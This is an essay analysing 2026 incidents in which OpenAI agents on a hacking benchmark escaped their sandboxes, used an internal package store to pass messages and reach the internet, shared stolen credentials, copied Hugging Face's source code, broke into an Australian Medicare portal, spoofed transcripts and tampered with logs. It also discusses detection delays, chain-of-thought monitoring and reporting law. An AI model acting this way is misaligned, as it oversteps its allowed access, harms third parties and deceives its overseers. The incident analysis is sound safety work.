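OpenAI's package store was an internal server from which test agents could fetch software. OpenAI traced its misuse to a test within a day and let the test continue. Hugging Face spotted its intruder within two and a half days, but it took another week for anyone to identify it. Nobody noticed the intrusion at the Medicare portal for almost two months.

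### Half the evidence each

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to contain them. The agents escaped and searched Hugging Face for the test's answers.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent first obtained private credentials from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Within 26 minutes, an agent had posted them where the others could use them. Agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on Monday, 44 hours after the first credentials were obtained. The agents' last action came at 14:14 that day, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*,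 a summary of Hugging Face's own account by the IT company noze. Containment on Hugging Face's side therefore took about 58 hours.

Hugging Face observed the intrusion first. An AI model that sorts the company's security alerts helped flag it, according to the *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that Hugging Face published on 16 July. By then, staff had concluded that the intruder was an autonomous AI system but didn't know which model it ran on.

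The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's servers, but nobody connected it to the breach. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI learned from this that it was responsible, according to Willison's account of OpenAI's talk at a security conference (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server.

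Each company had evidence that the other needed. A routine request to cancel some passwords led them to combine it, and without that request, attributing the intrusion could have taken much longer. Until then, Hugging Face could lock the agents out but couldn't stop them from running.

OpenAI took longer to finish stopping them. By 23 July it had reports that every workload using that family of models was down, but it then found one more saved version of the model, which it shut down on 29 July. Anyone who had accepted the earlier reports as verification would have missed that version.

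### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a chance to prevent the breach two weeks earlier. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package store, and the next day a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store to leave one another messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

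The agents continued until their activity overloaded the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, rebuilt it and closed the route the agents had used. The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and testing resumed on the 7th. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached the public internet again by another route.

Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed soon after the rebuild, but those failures were little evidence that the fix would last. The rule of three doesn't apply to agents that keep trying other routes until something works.

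OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. Some of their own responders had known since June. Similarly, the Lion Air captain knew that the trim had run away, but the next crew did not learn this from his log.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

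Outsiders have checked this part of the story least. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alert of 27 June and the week OpenAI took to recognise the agents as its own. The account of those days comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

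### Eighty-eight days at Medicare

The Medicare portal publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into it between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in San Francisco). The agent retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

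| Stage | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | 61% |
| From the record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | 32% |
| From the email to the first person reading it | 1.5 days | 2% |
| From the reading to taking the portal offline | 4 days | 5% |

OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search the records of billions of past agent runs. Because the records were its own, it learned of the break-in and whose agent was responsible at the same time. Its delay in notifying Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, is harder to excuse. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't write to the agency until 10 September.

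It sent the email at 2:42 a.m. to an address for security tips from the public. Staff read the email during a daily check of that inbox the following afternoon, a Friday, and began testing the claim on Monday. They confirmed the weakness on Tuesday and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on the 19th, nine days after the email.

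Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long". Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that OpenAI's notice was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites Australia's ABC. Both criticisms are fair, but sending the notice to the right place would have saved a few days at most, because OpenAI was responsible for about 83 of the 88 days.

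OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the government rated the impact as low. Services Australia sensibly checked its own logs to confirm that the agent had done no more than the email described, because the only other evidence came from the company whose agent had broken in.

### Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's September run

Companies other than OpenAI were also slow to disclose incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The incidents dated back to April, so the earliest was between 91 and 120 days old when disclosed. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported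 incidents months after they happened.

OpenAI was much quicker in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and made the incident public within five days, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This was a far easier case than hundreds of agents attacking another company, because OpenAI saw the incident itself and it involved a single agent in a single run.

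### Why nobody saw it sooner

The June alert came from a hacking test, where an agent may probe one computer after another as part of its task. In an ordinary office network, the same behaviour would be a strong sign of an intruder.

Suppose agents probe the network in every real escape and in half of all harmless hacking runs. An alert about probing then only doubles the odds that something has escaped. If one in 1,000 ordinary programs probed the network, the same alert would multiply the odds by 1,000. Tracing the probing to a test gave the responders an innocent explanation for it, but didn't show that the agents were still inside the test.

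The number of agents made the pattern harder to see. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 194 hours to read them all. Reading only one agent's record wouldn't have been enough. On 10 July, for example, one agent found and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials, which agents in other runs could then use.

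The records were not fully reliable. noze reports that investigators found 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says that agents tried to tamper with logs. A supervisor who relies on logs that an agent can alter is relying on the agent's own account of what it did. Hugging Face's own records were better evidence because they came from the target of the break-in.

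People outside OpenAI were also the only ones who could see much of the harm. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them publicly, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Even outsiders had little to notice, because an intruder that copies files and leaves everything working, like a silent defect, causes no visible failure. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent wasn't trying to break things and behaved somewhat cautiously.

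Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but noze reports that no one had combined them or raised their priority. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. A person who spent a minute on each action would need about 293 hours to review them all.

Hugging Face used AI models to do the analysis within hours, but lost some time at first because the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked its requests. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and it advises other companies to choose one before they need it.

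### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's main change is to monitor more of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write while they work. It had mostly monitored its staff's use of coding agents. It is extending this to training runs and tests, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. An automated monitor looks for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards.

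The monitoring system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging a problem, and it pages someone at any hour for the most severe cases. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

Under the new rule, people would stop a run if they were unsure about it. On 27 June, they let the run continue despite being unsure. Such a rule could have helped Knight Capital's staff in 2012.

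The two targets add up to an hour. On 19 July OpenAI's alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Staff deleted that account about eight hours later. A team that met both targets would have paused the activity by 13:03, before the agents read the secrets or created the account, provided it knew which run to stop.

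| Time from alert to stop | Agent actions at the pace of 11 July |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 320 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | 1,780 |
| 8 days | 61,000 |

The table uses the 7,677 actions that Hugging Face recorded on the busiest day of the attack. Even a successful one-hour response would leave a few hundred actions to investigate.

OpenAI's report gives target response times but no measured ones. It says the current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how early it would detect the next one. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had the same limitation.

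Whether staff can keep to the rule will depend on the number of false alarms. If OpenAI ran a billion agent sessions a year and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 100,000, there would be 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day. Checking each for half an hour would take almost 14 hours of work a day.

The 30 minutes also start only when the monitor flags something, so a faster response would not have helped with the Medicare break-in, which went unnoticed for up to 54 days.

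Other changes depend less on people noticing an intrusion. OpenAI removed the package store from its research systems, cut the network connections that agents could use, and required stronger sandboxes. In September it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had more safeguards. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

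OpenAI also tested safeguards that its customers already get. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record tested. The customer version of its coding tool made agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. These results are encouraging for customers, but OpenAI had turned such protections off in July to measure the models' full abilities. Tests run that way depend mainly on the barriers that keep agents from reaching outside systems.

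Hugging Face's attackers did most of their work over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

### When companies tell the public

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing cases where models act against their instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks: six business days for cases that are ready to publish, 12 for those needing minor investigation, and no fixed timetable for complex ones.

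OpenAI published six reports on 16 September. It had discovered the incidents between May and August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The reports came out 114 days after the discoveries on 25 May, 69 days after one on 9 July, and 38 days after one on 9 August. The later discoveries had shorter delays because OpenAI released all the reports at once, so the decrease doesn't mean it was reporting incidents faster.

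If the 12-day target had applied to the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have published by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed the agency. But the complex track covers cases where OpenAI may need to notify a third party. An intrusion into somebody else's system would probably be on that track, so there would be no deadline for informing the people who most urgently need to know.

Publishing quickly can also conflict with what a victim wants. In September the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to comment publicly without the agency's agreement. Such a request is reasonable while a weakness remains unfixed, so private notice should come well before publication.

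A short deadline also limits how much anyone can explain. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR suggests narrower early reports for the basic facts. The owner of a hacked server needs to know the date, the server and the files involved, but not why the model behaved as it did.

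### Reporting deadlines in law

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | Nobody | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | National regulators | In practice, the same dates |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities | 1 January 2026 |

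The EU dates are later than those the Act first set because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them. It sets no response time. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run on 27 June but decided not to, so a rule that only guarantees a working stop button would not have helped.

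Article 73 would have been too slow to protect Hugging Face, since the whole attack lasted less than three days. It might have sped up the Medicare notice, because 15 days from 12 August is 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Whether that exception includes a test that reached the real world by accident is open to dispute. Article 55 separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days.

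SB 53 was already in force and can apply to models that a company uses only internally, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get round its controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Medicare break-in almost certainly falls outside this definition of an incident. The Hugging Face attack is a debatable case, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls but were seeking test answers.

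The SB 53 and Article 73 deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never reads its logs can never miss them. The reports go to the authorities, not to the victims. Starting the deadlines at the time of the action would encourage companies to look sooner, but it might also make them reluctant to search old records. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a voluntary search. A better rule would require prompt monitoring and give companies some credit for incidents they find and report themselves.

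An Australian government taskforce is examining gaps in the reporting rules, and officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken any existing Australian law, The Insider reports. The government plans to pass AI safety legislation in early 2027.

### Actions that nobody can take back

People who review an action afterwards can undo it or prevent the next one. If the action is irreversible, they can only prevent the next one, which doesn't help the first victim. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but it couldn't undo the copying of its source code. The loss of the code became irreversible 44 hours after the first disclosure, and containment took about 58 hours. A loop 14 hours faster would have prevented that loss.

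When agents share methods, a slow review gives even the next victim less protection. Agents in separate runs repeated the first successful trick soon after one of them found it. If hundreds of agents can copy a method, reviewers who take a week will probably find that it has been used many times.

This is a good argument for checking irreversible actions, such as sending data outside a company or using somebody else's password, before they happen. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample Anthropic studied appeared irreversible. But at that rate, a company whose agents make a million calls a day would still have 8,000 to approve, which would take 67 hours at 30 seconds each. People would soon approve them by habit, so software has to block most of them automatically and leave only the unusual ones to a person.

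Dangerous actions are also hard to list in advance. OpenAI did not expect a store of software packages to become a way onto the internet. Limiting what agents can reach is safer than listing everything they mustn't do, though it makes some legitimate work slower or impossible.

Review after the fact may still be enough where the worst possible outcome is small. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact at Medicare relatively minor, and closing every public statistics website to AI agents would be an excessive way to prevent a repeat. But the harm was limited because of what the portal contained, not because the agent showed restraint. Before breaking into the portal, the same agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another Australian agency.
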